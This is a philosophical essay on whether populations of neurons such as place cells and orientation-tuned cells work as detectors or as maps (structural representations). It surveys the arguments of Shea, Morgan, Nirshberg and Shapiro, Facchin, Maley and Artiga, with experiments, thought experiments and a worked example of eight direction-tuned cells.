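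Now suppose that a sensor constantly detected where the car was and moved the pin to the matching point on the card. The card would look the same and have the same correspondence with the track. But the car would no longer need the distances on the card to work out where it was, so Shea says it would not be exploiting the correspondence. Whether place cells form a map might similarly depend on what the rat is doing. A rat could be using them as detectors when it only checks its current position, and as a map when it plans.

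In later work, Shea distinguishes structural representations from organised families of representations, in which similar vehicles stand for similar things. Honeybees use a dance to tell other bees where to find nectar, and similar dances stand for similar directions. A bee can therefore follow a dance it has never seen before, and a slightly inaccurate dance still sends it roughly the right way. But on the usual account, a bee follows one dance at a time and does not compare it with others, so Shea does not count the dances as a map.

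The distinction limits Churchland's proposal. Edges at 70 and 75 degrees are similar, and so are the population states for them, but that only makes the states an organised family. To be a map on Shea's account, the states would have to be used together in a single task, as they might be when someone judges how much two edges differ in tilt.

A defender of the detector view could reply that the link between two place cells is itself a detector, which indicates that two places are close together. Shea accepts that the link usually carries this information, since the rat acquired the link by moving between the places. But he thinks two features distinguish place cells from a set of detectors. First, the brain can treat the co-activation of any two cells as one step in a route, so it needs no separate rule for each pair. Second, a new cell could come to represent a place solely through its links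 with other cells, even if it never fired when the rat was there, much as an unlabelled dot on a road map represents a particular town because of its position. The second case is so far only a thought experiment.

Shea also suggests choosing between rival correspondences by asking which would improve performance most if it became more accurate. Constantinescu and colleagues (2016) trained people on cartoon birds that varied in the length of their necks and legs, and found brain activity that matched this two-dimensional space. A better match with leg length alone would have helped the participants adjust one bird to look like another, but a better match with both lengths would have helped more. A better match with the overall size of the picture would have made almost no difference. By this test, the activity represented the two lengths together.

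### Experiments on place cells

Gładziejewski and Miłkowski imagine an experiment that would test the map view directly. An experimenter would put a rat in a maze it had already learned, distort the co-activation of its place cells by a certain amount, and measure how well it found the food. If the rat exploits the correspondence between co-activation and the maze's layout, its performance should fall in proportion to the distortion.

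The experiment is hard to design because, to count as an intervention test, it has to leave each cell's own link to the world intact. While a rat is running through a maze, the places where two cells fire largely determine how often they fire together, so changing their co-activation then would probably also change where at least one of them fired. It would be cleaner to alter the order of the sequences during rest, leave the cells' responses during movement unchanged, and see whether the rat then chose worse routes. Blocking replay would not be enough, because it would remove the cells' activity as well as the relations among them.

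The closest experiment to date stimulated the cells themselves. Robinson, Descamps and colleagues (2020), in *Targeted Activation of Hippocampal Place Cells Drives Memory-Guided Spatial Behavior*, trained mice to run along a two-metre virtual track with their heads held still. To earn sugar water, a mouse had to wait three seconds in a reward zone near the end and lick at least three times. It failed if it licked more than ten times elsewhere or ran into the back wall. Before any stimulation, the mice succeeded on about 61% of trials.

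The experimenters recorded about 605 neurons per session, of which about 141 were place cells. They then used light to activate selected cells for one second as the mouse passed the middle of the track:

| Cells stimulated | Main effect |
|---|---|
| Place cells for the reward zone | More licking in the middle of the track, before the mouse reached the reward zone |
| Place cells for the start of the track | More trials in which the mouse ran past the reward zone, compared with stimulating reward-zone cells |
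| Cells that were not place cells | No increase in licking, although more neurons responded |

On average, only about 15 reward-zone cells responded to the light, so a small group of place cells can change what a mouse does. This is much better evidence than a correlation between firing and behaviour.

But the detector view predicts the result with reward-zone cells, as it predicts that stimulating MT cells will shift a monkey's judgements. The result with start-zone cells is more interesting, because the mice overshot after the stimulation had ended. Perhaps they thought they were nearer the start than they were, and kept running to cover the remaining distance. That would require something like a map of the track. Or the stimulation might have had a lasting effect on the network that kept the mice running without licking, as they normally do near the start. Robinson and colleagues did find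 lasting changes in the activity of other place cells, and some cells' preferred places shifted after the stimulation.

The experiment was also a poor intervention test because it made cells fire in places they don't normally stand for, which breaks each cell's own link to the world. The same problem affects an experiment on the entorhinal cortex, which supplies much of the hippocampus's input. *A consistent map in the medial entorhinal cortex supports spatial memory* (2024) reports that mice performed better on a four-metre track when their cells in this region responded more consistently from one run to the next. The experimenters also stimulated the region with light and concluded that spatial memory needs this consistency. But a cell that responds differently on each run is also a worse detector.

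Robinson and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which researchers stimulated a bundle of fibres involved in reward each time a certain place cell fired while an animal slept. After waking, the animal was more likely to visit that cell's preferred place. So the cell's activity apparently kept its connection with the place even when the animal was elsewhere and asleep, as the map view requires. However, the stimulation might also have rewarded activity that occurred at the same time in other parts of the brain, and the experiment did not alter any relations among place cells.

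Altering those relations may be difficult. Jou, Hurtado and colleagues (2025), in *Optogenetic stimulation of memory-tagged neurons elicits endogenous patterns of neural activity*, used light to stimulate mouse hippocampal cells that had been active when the animals formed a memory. Cells throughout the recorded population adjusted their firing but kept their preferred places, and pairs of cells kept their tendency to fire together. The network seems to have compensated for the stimulation. Co-activation is therefore a stable feature of the hippocampus, as a map would require, but adding activity to some of the cells may not distort the structure enough to test whether the animal uses it.

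### The frog's fly detector

The argument that similarity causes success faces the objection that ordinary detectors satisfy the usual definition of a structural representation. This objection doesn't depend on any of these experiments. Artiga lists the philosophers Nirshberg and Shapiro among the critics who think detectors meet the definition. One of their examples is a cell in a frog's visual system that fires when a fly passes and makes the frog snap its tongue at the fly.

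Suppose an experimenter activates the cell when there is no fly. The frog snaps but catches nothing. The cell's firing explains what the frog does, and the match between the firing and the presence of a fly explains whether it succeeds. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski said the same about the rat: its map explains what it does, and the match between the map and the maze explains whether it succeeds. One could also replace the link in the rat's brain with a single cell that fires when the door is open, and every entry in the table of routes would stay the same. If the argument shows that rats have maps, it seems to show that frogs have maps of flies.

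The best reply is to concede that the argument doesn't distinguish maps from detectors. It shows that a match with the world can be a cause of success, but this is true of both. A map differs from a detector in the kind of match its success depends on, which is the first of Gładziejewski and Miłkowski's two marks.

Artiga makes this reply more precise by distinguishing two ways a system might use its states. It might use only the individual states, in which case a correspondence helps by ensuring that each state occurs at the right time. Or it might use the relations among the states as well, as a traveller uses the distances on a street map. The frog can catch flies without comparing the cell's firing with its silence. But a rat that picks the shorter of two sequences has to compare them, and it will pick badly if the relations among its place cells don't match those among the places.

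The second mark also separates the cases. The frog's cell does not fire until something small and dark moves past, whereas place cells can fire in the order of a route while the rat is lying still.

This reply would not satisfy Nirshberg and Shapiro, who argue that even a cell with only two states has a very coarse structural correspondence with the world, and that a detector is therefore just the simplest kind of map.

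## The view that detectors and maps differ only in degree

### Oil lights and fuel gauges

Morgan (2013) argues in *Representations gone mental* that detectors and maps in the brain differ only in degree. He compares them to a car's oil light, which is either on or off, and its fuel gauge, whose needle moves gradually as the tank empties. He argues that both are measuring instruments and that the light merely distinguishes fewer levels. He is arguing against Ramsey, who held that receptors only relay causes while structural representations stand in for things.

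Morgan begins with receptors whose activity varies with some quantity, such as the neurons that fruit flies use to avoid heat. More activity in these cells corresponds to a higher temperature. He then considers a cell with only two states that matter. The more active state still corresponds to higher temperatures, although many temperatures now share a state. Mathematicians call this kind of correspondence a homomorphism.

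He then compares two definitions. The psychologist Randy Gallistel requires that the states of a structural representation correspond to those of some system in the world, that causal influence from that system maintain the correspondence, and that the states guide behaviour towards the system. The philosopher Fred Dretske, who gave the best-known account of detectors, requires that a state reliably accompany some condition, and that evolution or learning has given it control over behaviour for that reason. The only real difference is that Gallistel requires a correspondence. According to the first step of his argument, every reliable detector has such a correspondence, so whatever meets one definition meets the other.

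Biological clocks illustrate the overlap. Most organisms, including plants, have an internal rhythm of about 24 hours that daylight keeps in time, and both Gallistel and Dretske count these clocks as representations. A Somali cavefish, whose ancestors lived in darkness for millions of years, has a 47-hour rhythm that no longer follows anything outside the fish, so it fails both of their definitions of representation.

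However, neither definition requires that behaviour depend on the relations among the states. Gallistel's conditions, as Morgan gives them, are that a correspondence exists and that the states guide behaviour. The frog's fly detector meets both conditions. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski also require that behaviour depend on the relations among the states, so Morgan's argument doesn't show that their distinction fails.

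Morgan also considers the reply that a difference of degree is still a difference, just as some people are bald even though no exact number of hairs marks the boundary. He accepts this but thinks it is irrelevant to his question, which is whether detectors represent anything at all. The difference may still matter to someone who wants to know how a population of neurons works.

### A series of springs

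Nirshberg and Shapiro (2020), in *Structural and indicator representations*, reach Morgan's conclusion through a thought experiment about scales. An ordinary spring stretches smoothly as the load on it grows. They imagine another, spring1, that stretches by a centimetre for each full gram and does not stretch in between. Loads of 1.2 and 1.9 grams therefore stretch it to the same length. But a greater length always means a heavier load, and a grocer could still use the spring to weigh potatoes. Spring1 seems to represent weight as the smooth spring does, only less precisely.

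The next spring moves once every 2 grams, and later ones move once every 4, 8 and 16. The correspondence gets coarser each time but never disappears. The last spring moves only when the load reaches 100 kilograms, so it is in effect a switch. Nirshberg and Shapiro conclude that a switch is the coarsest possible map of weight. They compare it to a map of Madison that shows only the surrounding lakes, which is still a map of Madison.

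Maley points out that the last spring needs an upper limit. Otherwise it would move again at 200 kilograms, which would make it a very crude scale and not a switch. If the limit is just under 200, a spring that moves every 50 kilograms has four possible lengths and one that moves every 100 has two.

The series shows that an order among weights can remain when almost all detail is lost, but not that anything uses the order. Suppose the 100-kilogram spring sets off an alarm in an overloaded lift. The alarm works as long as the spring is in its longer state at the right times. Now suppose a porter hangs two crates from the spring, one after the other, and carries the one that stretches it less. The porter compares two states of the spring, and would choose the wrong crate if heavy loads made it shorter.

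The same spring works as a detector in the lift and as a rough map for the porter. Someone could also connect a smooth spring to an alarm that goes off at a single length. The number of states a device has therefore doesn't determine whether the relations among those states matter, and Nirshberg and Shapiro's springs differ only in how many states they have.

### Sixteen cells in a sheet and in a row

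Gładziejewski and Miłkowski tried to distinguish detectors from maps with the example of a scrambled thermostat, which resembles the scrambled photoreceptor in the list argument. The thermostat's metal strip has a shape at 33 degrees that is more like its shape at 17 than at 34, but the furnace still switches correctly. Nirshberg and Shapiro reply that the strip may only look disordered. They suggest that if a set of detectors controls the furnace properly, its states may stand in the same relations to one another as the temperatures do, and an observer needs the right key to see this.

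They support the reply with an example based on the psychologist Stephen Kosslyn's work on mental images. A sheet of visual cortex has 16 cells, each either on or off, and the four in the middle are on:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 4 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 |
| Row 3 | 3 | 7 (on) | 11 (on) | 15 |
| Row 2 | 2 | 6 (on) | 10 (on) | 14 |
| Row 1 | 1 | 5 | 9 | 13 |

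If we now put the cells in a single row in numerical order, cells 6, 7, 10 and 11 are still on, but they no longer look like a square. A reader that treats cell 7 as above cell 6, and cell 10 as to the right of cell 6, still gets the same square from the row as from the sheet. It also has to ignore that cells 4 and 5 are now side by side, since cell 4 comes from the top of the first column and cell 5 from the bottom of the second.

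Nirshberg and Shapiro add that the cells could be scattered across the cortex without losing the resemblance. Even when neatly arranged in a sheet, the same four cells would depict a diamond rather than a square if the reader treated "above" as meaning "diagonal to".

So an array of detectors can be a map wherever its cells lie, as long as something downstream uses the relations among them. For example, a circuit could detect horizontal lines by checking whether a cell and its right-hand neighbour are both on. It would detect the bottom of the square by pairing cell 6 with cell 10. Moving the cells without changing their connections would not affect the circuit. But if the circuit were rewired to pair cell 6 with cell 13 instead, it would miss the line, even though every cell would still respond to its own part of the scene.

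The example applies less well to the scrambled thermostat. The circuit combines several cells and depends on which ones count as neighbours, while the thermostat responds to one shape at a time. Someone could write a key ordering the strip's shapes by temperature, but the key would play no part in how the thermostat works.

### The alarm calls of vervet monkeys

Nirshberg and Shapiro do not think every set of detectors forms a map. They accept Shea's example of vervet monkeys, which give one alarm call for eagles, another for leopards and a third for snakes. Eagles are usually higher up than leopards, and leopards higher than snakes, so someone could define an order among the calls that matches the predators' heights. But the monkeys gain nothing from that order, because each call has its own meaning and its own response. Nirshberg and Shapiro conclude that the calls together are not a structural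 representation. They still think each individual call is a structural representation, since its presence or absence corresponds to the presence or absence of a predator.

This concession matters more for tuned neurons than the springs do, because it allows that a population can consist of tiny maps without being a map itself. A V1 cell might be a coarse map of orientation, in Nirshberg and Shapiro's sense, even if the brain doesn't use any relation between that cell and the next.

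It also restores a difference in kind between populations. Either some relation among the members helps with the task or none does, and adding detail doesn't turn one case into the other. A hundred vervet calls for a hundred predators would be no more of a map than three calls are, but 16 on-off cells can be a map if a circuit uses the relations among them. Nirshberg and Shapiro could reply that populations that use their relations vary in how much they depend on them. That seems right, but the vervet calls would still not depend on such relations at all.

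Cases just above zero are harder to classify. In *Organized Representations Forming a Computationally Useful Processing Structure*, Shea describes neurons whose firing rate rises with the number of objects an animal sees. A third neuron can add the rates of two such neurons. If each object contributes 2 spikes per second, three objects and four objects produce rates of 6 and 8, so the third neuron fires at 14, which stands for seven.

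If we scramble the code in the first two neurons so that three objects produce a rate of 10 and five produce a rate of 6, and leave everything else alone, three plus four gives 18, which stands for nine. Each rate still has its own link to a number, but the circuit adds incorrectly because the relations among the rates have changed. By the intervention test, the circuit therefore seems to exploit a structural correspondence.

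Shea nevertheless classes these neurons, like the honeybee's dance, as an organised family and not a structural representation. The circuit never compares two rates from the same neuron, and no relation between rates stands for a relation between numbers. Vervet calls lack even this organisation, because each call could depend on a separate mechanism. Whether the adding circuit belongs with detectors or maps depends on what counts as using a relation, and Artiga argues that the notion of structural representation can be understood in different ways.

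### Detectors that meet the strictest conditions

In *Structural representations do not meet the job description challenge*, Facchin argues that some detectors meet all four conditions of the strictest definition of a map he knows, which comes from Gładziejewski. A map must have a structure like its target's, and the system must exploit that likeness when it acts. The system must also be able to use the map without being in contact with the target, and to detect the map's errors. The challenge in the title is Ramsey's demand that anyone who calls a state a representation explain how it functions as one.

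Facchin's argument about exploitation relies on timing. If a room goes from cold to warm to hot, the thermostat's strip must go through the corresponding states in the same order. If the strip goes from cold to hot to warm instead, the furnace will switch at the wrong time. The thermostat therefore depends on a match between two sequences. Facchin says the same about vervets, which must give their calls in the order the predators appear. He finds an exploited correspondence in the example that Nirshberg and Shapiro conceded.

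But the order of the strip's states is fixed once each state occurs at its own temperature. Nobody could change the order while keeping those pairings, so the intervention test can't be applied. Facchin himself says that the timing matches only because the states indicate the temperatures. A plain list of states and their effects would explain the thermostat just as well.

His examples for the other conditions are more persuasive. Harvey and colleagues used artificial evolution to produce a robot controller that tracked a moving target. When the target was out of view, noise circulating in one of the controller's touch-sensor units made the robot turn and look for it.

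Another robot, by Bovet, had a small network for each sense and one for its motors. Each network compared its current state with the state predicted from the other networks, and the mismatch drove the robot. The robot learned to find a reward in a T-shaped maze, although it had no contact with the reward at the start of each trial. If Facchin is right that these robots contain only detectors, then Gładziejewski and Miłkowski's second mark, control from inside the system, is not unique to maps.

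Facchin also imagines a smoke alarm for fires that give off heavy fumes. The fumes stay near the floor, out of reach of the ceiling sensor, and linger after the fire is out. While the sensor detects ordinary smoke, it charges a capacitor, which later discharges slowly and keeps the siren going. A longer fire produces more fumes and more charge, so the charge corresponds to the fumes even though they never touch the device. A timer silences the siren if the room doesn't get hot, since the lack of heat suggests a false alarm.

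Facchin argues that the capacitor meets all four conditions, yet it works as a battery. Morgan, like Nirshberg and Shapiro, puts detectors and maps in one category and is willing to call both representations. Facchin also puts them in one category but concludes that neither is a representation, at least on this definition. In later work, Facchin no longer treats the definition as the only one, because some writers mean a single vehicle with many parts, such as a street map, and others mean a set of separate vehicles.

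### Coarse cells in a fine-grained population

Maley agrees with Nirshberg and Shapiro about some detectors but not all. He thinks structural representation is the same as analog representation, in which one magnitude stands for another, as the height of the liquid in a thermometer stands for temperature.

Maley's example is the conveyor belt at a supermarket checkout. One kind of sensor measures how far away the groceries are and stops the belt when they get close enough. Another stops the belt when the groceries break a beam of light. Both have only two outputs, but an engineer could give the first sensor ten outputs for ten distances, so its two outputs are a coarse version of a graded scale. Maley says that the second sensor's outputs don't correspond to a graded scale, because an object either breaks the beam or doesn't. This may depend on how one describes the beam, since a carton that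 blocks half of it lets through half the light. The point is clearer for vervet calls, because eagles, leopards and snakes don't fall on a single scale.

In many tuned populations, each cell indicates only roughly a variable that the population specifies precisely. For example, nine on-off cells could respond to the orientation of an edge, with the first on from 0 up to 90 degrees, the second from 10 up to 100, and so on to the ninth, which is on from 80 up to 170. Each cell narrows the orientation to half the range, but together they distinguish 18 bands of 10 degrees.

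An edge at 25 degrees turns on the first three cells, and an edge at 55 degrees turns on the first six. These population states differ in three cells, and the edges are three bands apart. For every pair of bands, the number of cells that differ equals the distance in bands, counted the shorter way round the circle.

The brain might read these cells in either of two ways. A "list" reader would have a separate response to each of the 18 patterns. A "counting" reader would judge how far an edge had turned from the number of cells that changed. Applied to this case, the four positions have different implications:

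| | One cell | The nine cells together |
|---|---|---|
| Morgan | A coarse map | A finer map, with either reader |
| Nirshberg and Shapiro | A coarse map | A map with the counting reader but not with the list reader |
| Facchin (2021) | A relay | No more a representation than one cell is |
| Maley | A coarse map, because orientation is graded | A map with either reader, if the cells represent orientation at all |

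Maley's verdict on the population depends on a match between two magnitudes, the number of cells that differ and the angle between the edges. He makes a similar point about the map in a shopping centre, where each marker is either present or absent but the distances between markers match distances in the building. He also warns that a structure the whole population preserves may not be evident in a single neuron that only fires or stays silent. But he deliberately leaves open what makes something a representation, so his account doesn't distinguish between the two readers.

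Only Nirshberg and Shapiro's verdict depends on the reader, and an experiment could help distinguish the readers. Experimenters could train an animal to judge 30-degree turns that start near vertical, then test it on 30-degree turns that start near horizontal. A counting reader should handle the new turns immediately, because three cells change in both cases, but a list reader would need to learn the new pairs of patterns.

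The intervention test is harder to apply here. An experimenter could reassign the 18 patterns to different bands, so that similar patterns no longer went with similar orientations. Each pattern would still be linked to its own band, but the individual cells would respond to different edges. Whether this test is fair depends on whether the vehicle is the single cell or the pattern across all nine cells.

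## What counts as using the relations among neurons

Most writers on both sides accept that a map is a structural correspondence that a system uses to do something. But they mean different things by "uses", so the same population of neurons can be a map under one definition and a set of detectors under another. Artiga sets out five definitions, each stricter than the one before.

### From a cricket's ear to a rat's plans

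On the loosest definition, a system uses a correspondence if the correspondence helps to explain why the system succeeds. Artiga's example is a cricket's on-off cell for detecting bats. Suppose the cell fires 50 times as fast when it is on as when it is off, and the bat's ultrasound has 20,000 times the frequency of background noise. The ratio of firing rates then corresponds to the ratio of sound frequencies as long as the cell is on when there is a bat and off when there isn't, which is also what lets the cricket escape. Detectors therefore count as structural representations on this definition. Artiga thinks that Morgan, Facchin, and Nirshberg and Shapiro are probably right about this definition, but that their opponents had a stricter one in mind.

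A stricter definition requires the system to use the relations among its states as well as the states themselves. A bee that has tasted sugar along with a certain odour learns to stick out its tongue when it smells the odour. Its brain has one state for the odour, another for the sugar and a connection between them. The connection is useful only if the odour goes with sugar.

Artiga imagines a child who paints all the flowers in a garden pink. The bees nearby learn to connect pink with nectar, while bees beside a sunflower field learn to connect yellow with it. When the paint disappears, the first group does worse. Those bees can still detect pink and nectar as well as ever, so the fault is in the connection between the two states. But this definition is still easy to meet, because two detectors joined by a wire would satisfy it.

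Shea's account also requires something in the system to be sensitive to the relation. The bee's brain passes activity along the connection, but probably nothing in it responds to the connection's strength. Artiga gives an example of a mechanism that does meet the condition, a proposed solution to the binding problem. When someone sees a yellow circle and a green square, different parts of the brain process colour and shape, so the brain has to keep track of which colour goes with which shape. Under the proposed solution, the cells for "yellow" and "round" may fire in time with each other because they respond to the same object.

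Kreiter and Singer (1996) found some support for this in an awake macaque. They recorded two cells in the middle temporal area, each of which responded to its own part of the scene. The cells fired in synchrony when a single bar crossed both parts, but not when a separate bar crossed each part. *Neurophenomenal Structuralism and the Role of Computational Context* (2024) notes that the brain can use this synchrony only if other neurons detect it. Some neurons may be coincidence detectors, but the role of synchrony in binding is still a hypothesis.

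Even if the hypothesis is right, synchrony only ever means that two features belong to one object. The next definition therefore requires what Gallistel calls a rich correspondence, in which the brain performs several mathematical operations on its states. The numbers on football shirts are a poor correspondence. We can use them to tell whether the player who scored also committed a foul, but the sum of two shirt numbers has no meaning.

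Template matching is richer. An insect that finds food near a landmark stores a snapshot of the view from that spot. It later compares the snapshot with its current view and moves to reduce the difference. Researchers disagree about how bees calculate the difference. One model averages the directions of the landmarks in each view and subtracts one average from the other, while another compares brightness within windows of three by three pixels. In either case, the difference between two states of the brain stands for the distance between two places.

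The strictest definition also requires offline use, meaning use that isn't driven by current input from the environment. Artiga's example is a rat that compares routes by activating sequences of place cells before it sets off, if rats do plan this way.

### One kind or several

Artiga doubts that these features belong together. If structural representation is a natural kind, its defining features should tend to occur together, as the features of a biological species do. The examples can be set out as follows, assuming that the hypotheses about synchrony and planning are correct:

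| Mechanism | Uses relations | Has a part that responds to the relation | Performs several operations | Works offline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cricket's on-off cell | No | No | No | No |
| Bee's learned connection | Yes | Probably not | No | No |
| Synchrony | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Template matching | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Rat's route planning | Yes | Yes | Probably | Yes |
| Biological clock | No | No | No | Yes |

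In the first five rows, each example meets one more condition than the last, but only because Artiga chose them that way. The clock doesn't fit this pattern, because it can keep time for days without daylight, and so works offline, yet may be no more than a detector of the time of day. Artiga compares the strict definitions to the concept of innateness, which the philosopher Paul Griffiths criticised for combining three separate ideas: that a trait develops in a fixed way, that it belongs to the nature of the species, and that it is an intended outcome.

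Artiga also doubts that using a correspondence is what makes the rat's map a clear case of representation. A detector also depends on a correspondence, in the loose sense, yet many people hesitate to call it a representation. Unlike the detector, the rat's map is rich and can be used offline, so those features may be what makes it a representation.

Maley, who equates structural with analog representation, replies that structural representations form a single robust kind found in both brains and machines. But Maley's account does not cover what a system does with its representations. Artiga allows that structural correspondence may well be a scientific kind and objects only to treating the many ways of using such a correspondence as a single kind, so the two claims are compatible. Artiga and Martínez (2025), in *Editors' introduction*, describe the concept of structural representation as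 still changing and its value as undecided.

The lack of a single kind doesn't matter much to someone who wants to know how a particular population of neurons works. Each column of the table represents a separate question about the population, and an experiment might answer one without answering the others.

### The altered thermostat

The intervention test applies to the first column. It varies how well the relations among the vehicles match the relations among the things they represent, while leaving each vehicle's own link to the world intact. Artiga counts it as some evidence of use if a stronger match makes the system more likely to do its job and a weaker match makes it less likely. Artiga points out that philosophers such as Churchland have described correspondences in neural networks without showing that the networks would pass this test.

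Gładziejewski and Miłkowski use an altered thermostat to argue that a detector can do its job even if the similarities among its states don't match the similarities among the things it detects. The shape of the thermostat's strip at 33 degrees is closer to its shape at 17 than to its shape at 34. They require only that the strip take this shape at 33 degrees and no other temperature, and that the shape put the furnace into the right state for 33 degrees.

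Exchanging two of the strip's shapes doesn't always require altering the switch as well. Suppose that the strip's curvature normally equals the temperature, and that the furnace is off whenever the curvature is above 20. If we exchange the shapes for 21 and 33 degrees, the curvature at 33 degrees is 21, which is closer to the shape for 17 than to the shape for 34. But both shapes are still above 20, so the furnace behaves as before. If we exchange the shapes for 18 and 33 degrees instead, the furnace comes on in a hot room, and someone has to fit a switch that responds correctly to the new shapes. The ordinary switch therefore depends on which side of 20 each shape falls, but not on how the shapes compare with one another.

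Nirshberg and Shapiro reply that the altered shapes may only look disordered, because the way a system uses its states determines which relations among them count. They also argue that resemblance achieves nothing by itself. The strip would not keep the room warm if someone installed it in a washing machine, and a map of Madison helps only a traveller who knows it is a map of Madison. They conclude that the design of the whole system explains success at least as much as the resemblance does.

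A resemblance does need a user. But if the user's responses are enough to create a relation among the states, every mechanism that works has a suitable relation, and correspondences are as easy to find as they would be without requiring a user. Shea makes this objection to Gallistel, who accepted correspondences that exist only through an "interpretive code". A table that gives a separate response to each symbol would qualify, even though nothing in it depends on how one symbol relates to another.

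Shea therefore requires that the relation exist independently of how later processing treats the vehicles, and that this processing respond to the relation systematically. If the relation is a delay between the firing of two cells, for instance, delays of one, two and three milliseconds should have effects that differ in an orderly way. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) similarly treats the effect of an internal relation on later processing as a separate question.

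One of Shea's examples shows that whether someone uses the relations among a set of vehicles can depend on the task. A teacher colours the names on a class list according to test scores, from blue for the lowest through green, yellow and orange to red for the highest. Someone looking up one pupil's score uses only one colour, while someone pairing pupils with very different scores uses the relations among the colours.

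### Eight cells and three readers

The same contrast applies to tuned neurons. Take eight cells that respond to the direction an animal faces, with preferred directions 45 degrees apart. Each cell's rate, in arbitrary units, is

rate = 1 + cos(direction − preferred direction)

The rates for three directions are:

| Direction faced | Cell at 0° | 45° | 90° | 135° | 180° | 225° | 270° | 315° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
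| 30° | 1.87 | 1.97 | 1.50 | 0.74 | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0.50 | 1.26 |
| 45° | 1.71 | 2.00 | 1.71 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.00 | 0.29 | 1.00 |
| 180° | 0.00 | 0.29 | 1.00 | 1.71 | 2.00 | 1.71 | 1.00 | 0.29 |

For the first row, the population vector calculated from the raw rates has a length of 4 and points to 30 degrees. With these tuning curves, the length is always half the number of cells, and the angle is always exactly right.

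Three readers could make use of this population:

- A table has one entry for each pattern of eight rates, with a response for each entry. Eight entries cover the eight preferred directions, but 30 degrees would need a ninth.
- A vector sum has two output neurons, which add up the rates with fixed weights. The weights are the cosines of the preferred directions for one output and the sines for the other, so together the outputs give the population vector.
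- A shift circuit keeps track of direction as the animal turns. For each turn of 45 degrees to the left, every cell passes its rate to the next cell round the circle. The pattern for 30 degrees becomes the pattern for 75.

Now exchange the patterns for 45 and 180 degrees, so that the animal's cells fire as in the bottom row when it faces 45 degrees and as in the middle row when it faces 180. If the vehicle is the whole pattern, each of the eight patterns still goes with exactly one of the eight directions, and no information about them is lost. (The individual cells do change their tuning. The cell that preferred 45 degrees now fires fastest at 180.)

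The table needs two new entries and then works perfectly.

The vector sum cannot recover so easily. With its old weights, it reports 180 degrees when the animal faces 45, and 45 when it faces 180. Learning could adjust the weights to make the total squared error over the eight directions as small as possible. But any weighted sum of these rates has the form

output = a + b cos φ + c sin φ

where φ is the direction that the pattern used to stand for. Choosing weights only sets the three numbers a, b and c, which is too little freedom to correct two patterns and leave the other six alone. The best choice recovers 16% of the variance in the cosine of the direction and 86% of the variance in the sine, or about 51% overall. The old weights would recover about 15%. The refitted reader also makes new mistakes. When the animal faces 0 degrees, where the pattern hasn't changed, it reports 312.

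The shift circuit starts correctly at 0 degrees. After a left turn of 45 degrees, it moves to the pattern that now stands for 180 degrees. Another left turn of 45 degrees takes it to the pattern for 90 degrees, which is correct. Over a full circle, it is wrong at two of the eight directions, and it will stay wrong there unless something rewires it.

New connections would not be enough if the cells only add up their weighted inputs. The patterns that used to stand for 0 and 180 degrees add up to 2 in every cell, and so do the patterns for 90 and 270. If two pairs of patterns have the same totals, such a circuit must turn them into pairs that also have the same totals. But after the exchange, one left turn should take the first pair to patterns that add up to 1 in the cell at 0 degrees, and the second pair to patterns that add up to 2 there. No set of weights can do both. The circuit would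 need an extra stage that recognised individual patterns, which would make it more like a table.

These failures depend on the broad tuning curves. If each cell fired only at its own preferred direction, each pattern would consist of one active cell, and the vector sum would be a table with eight entries. The vector sum could then recover completely by swapping the weights of two cells, and the shift circuit by redirecting four of its eight connections.

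So a population can keep all its information and still become useless to a particular reader. *Representational Acquisition Under Bounded Resources* (2026) proves an extreme version of this by constructing a reversible recoding that preserves all the information about the target. A reader that can inspect only a small part of the code learns nothing about the target, while one that can inspect enough of it doesn't have this problem. The paper connects the result to the dispute between Morgan, on one side, and Gładziejewski and Miłkowski, on the other, because it shows that only a reader with the right access to a correspondence can use it.

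According to Artiga and Martínez, Mann (2025) reaches the related conclusion that organising a set of vehicles can add to the information it carries, but some unorganised set could always carry as much. Mann suggests looking for the difference in how hard a problem is to solve. In the example, the table has to learn every direction separately. The vector sum can learn its weights from any three directions and will then be right about all the others, including 30 degrees, because every pattern is a weighted sum of those three. Exchanging two of the patterns removes this advantage.

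When the cells are noisy, the original order makes even the table's errors smaller. The table has to match patterns that are only close to the ones on its list, so it will sometimes select a neighbouring pattern by mistake. Before the exchange, each such mistake produces an error of 45 degrees. Afterwards, the pattern next to the one for 0 degrees stands for 180, and the error is 90 degrees on average.

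The proportion of exactly correct answers would not change, but the average error would double. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski don't specify how to measure success, and whether the table passes the intervention test depends on the measure. An animal that only needs to land within 45 degrees of its target would benefit from the order of the patterns even though its brain never compared any two of them.

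### Does the vector sum use relations?

The vector sum does badly when the relations among the patterns no longer match the relations among the directions, and retraining only partly helps. Under Artiga's test, this result is evidence that the relations among neurons are used. Yet the vector sum takes one pattern at a time, multiplies each neuron's firing rate by a weight and adds up the results. It does not compare the pattern for 30 degrees with the pattern for any other direction.

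The case fits the idea of an organised family, which Shea takes from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith. Shea stresses that such organisation makes processing easier, even if no relation among the vehicles represents anything. The vector sum is easy to build and quick to learn because similar directions have similar patterns. On this view, the vector sum needs an organised population but does not use it as a map.

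Someone might instead look for the relation within a single pattern, since the reader is sensitive to how the eight cells' rates compare. If all the rates double, the angle of the population vector stays the same, but if only the cell at 90 degrees doubles its rate in the first row of the table, the estimate moves from 30 to about 45 degrees.

But a map also needs that relation to stand for a relation among the things the cells stand for. In a similar case that Shea discusses, one neuron's rate represents the angle of the left eye and another's represents the angle of the right. The difference between the rates indicates how far away an object is, since the eyes turn inwards to look at something close. Shea does not count this as a structural representation, because the difference stands for the object's distance and not for a relation between the two eyes. Likewise, the balance among the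 eight rates stands for the direction the animal is facing, not for the angle between two cells' preferred directions.

The reader's weights do correspond to those angles. The weights for the cells at 0 and 45 degrees define arrows that are 45 degrees apart, and swapping two cells' arrows would make the estimate wrong. But this geometry is in the reader's synapses, and Shea's requirement rules out relations that exist only in how later processing treats the vehicles. A defender of the detector view can therefore describe the vector sum as a list of eight cells with an arrow for each.

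The same requirement is also a problem for the sheet of 16 cells that Nirshberg and Shapiro rearranged into a row. A circuit can treat one cell as above another wherever the cells are, but if "above" exists only in the circuit's wiring, the circuit is not using a relation that already holds among the cells. Nirshberg and Shapiro would still count this relation, because they think a relation counts if it is used. How one classifies both the sheet and the vector sum depends on whether one agrees with them.

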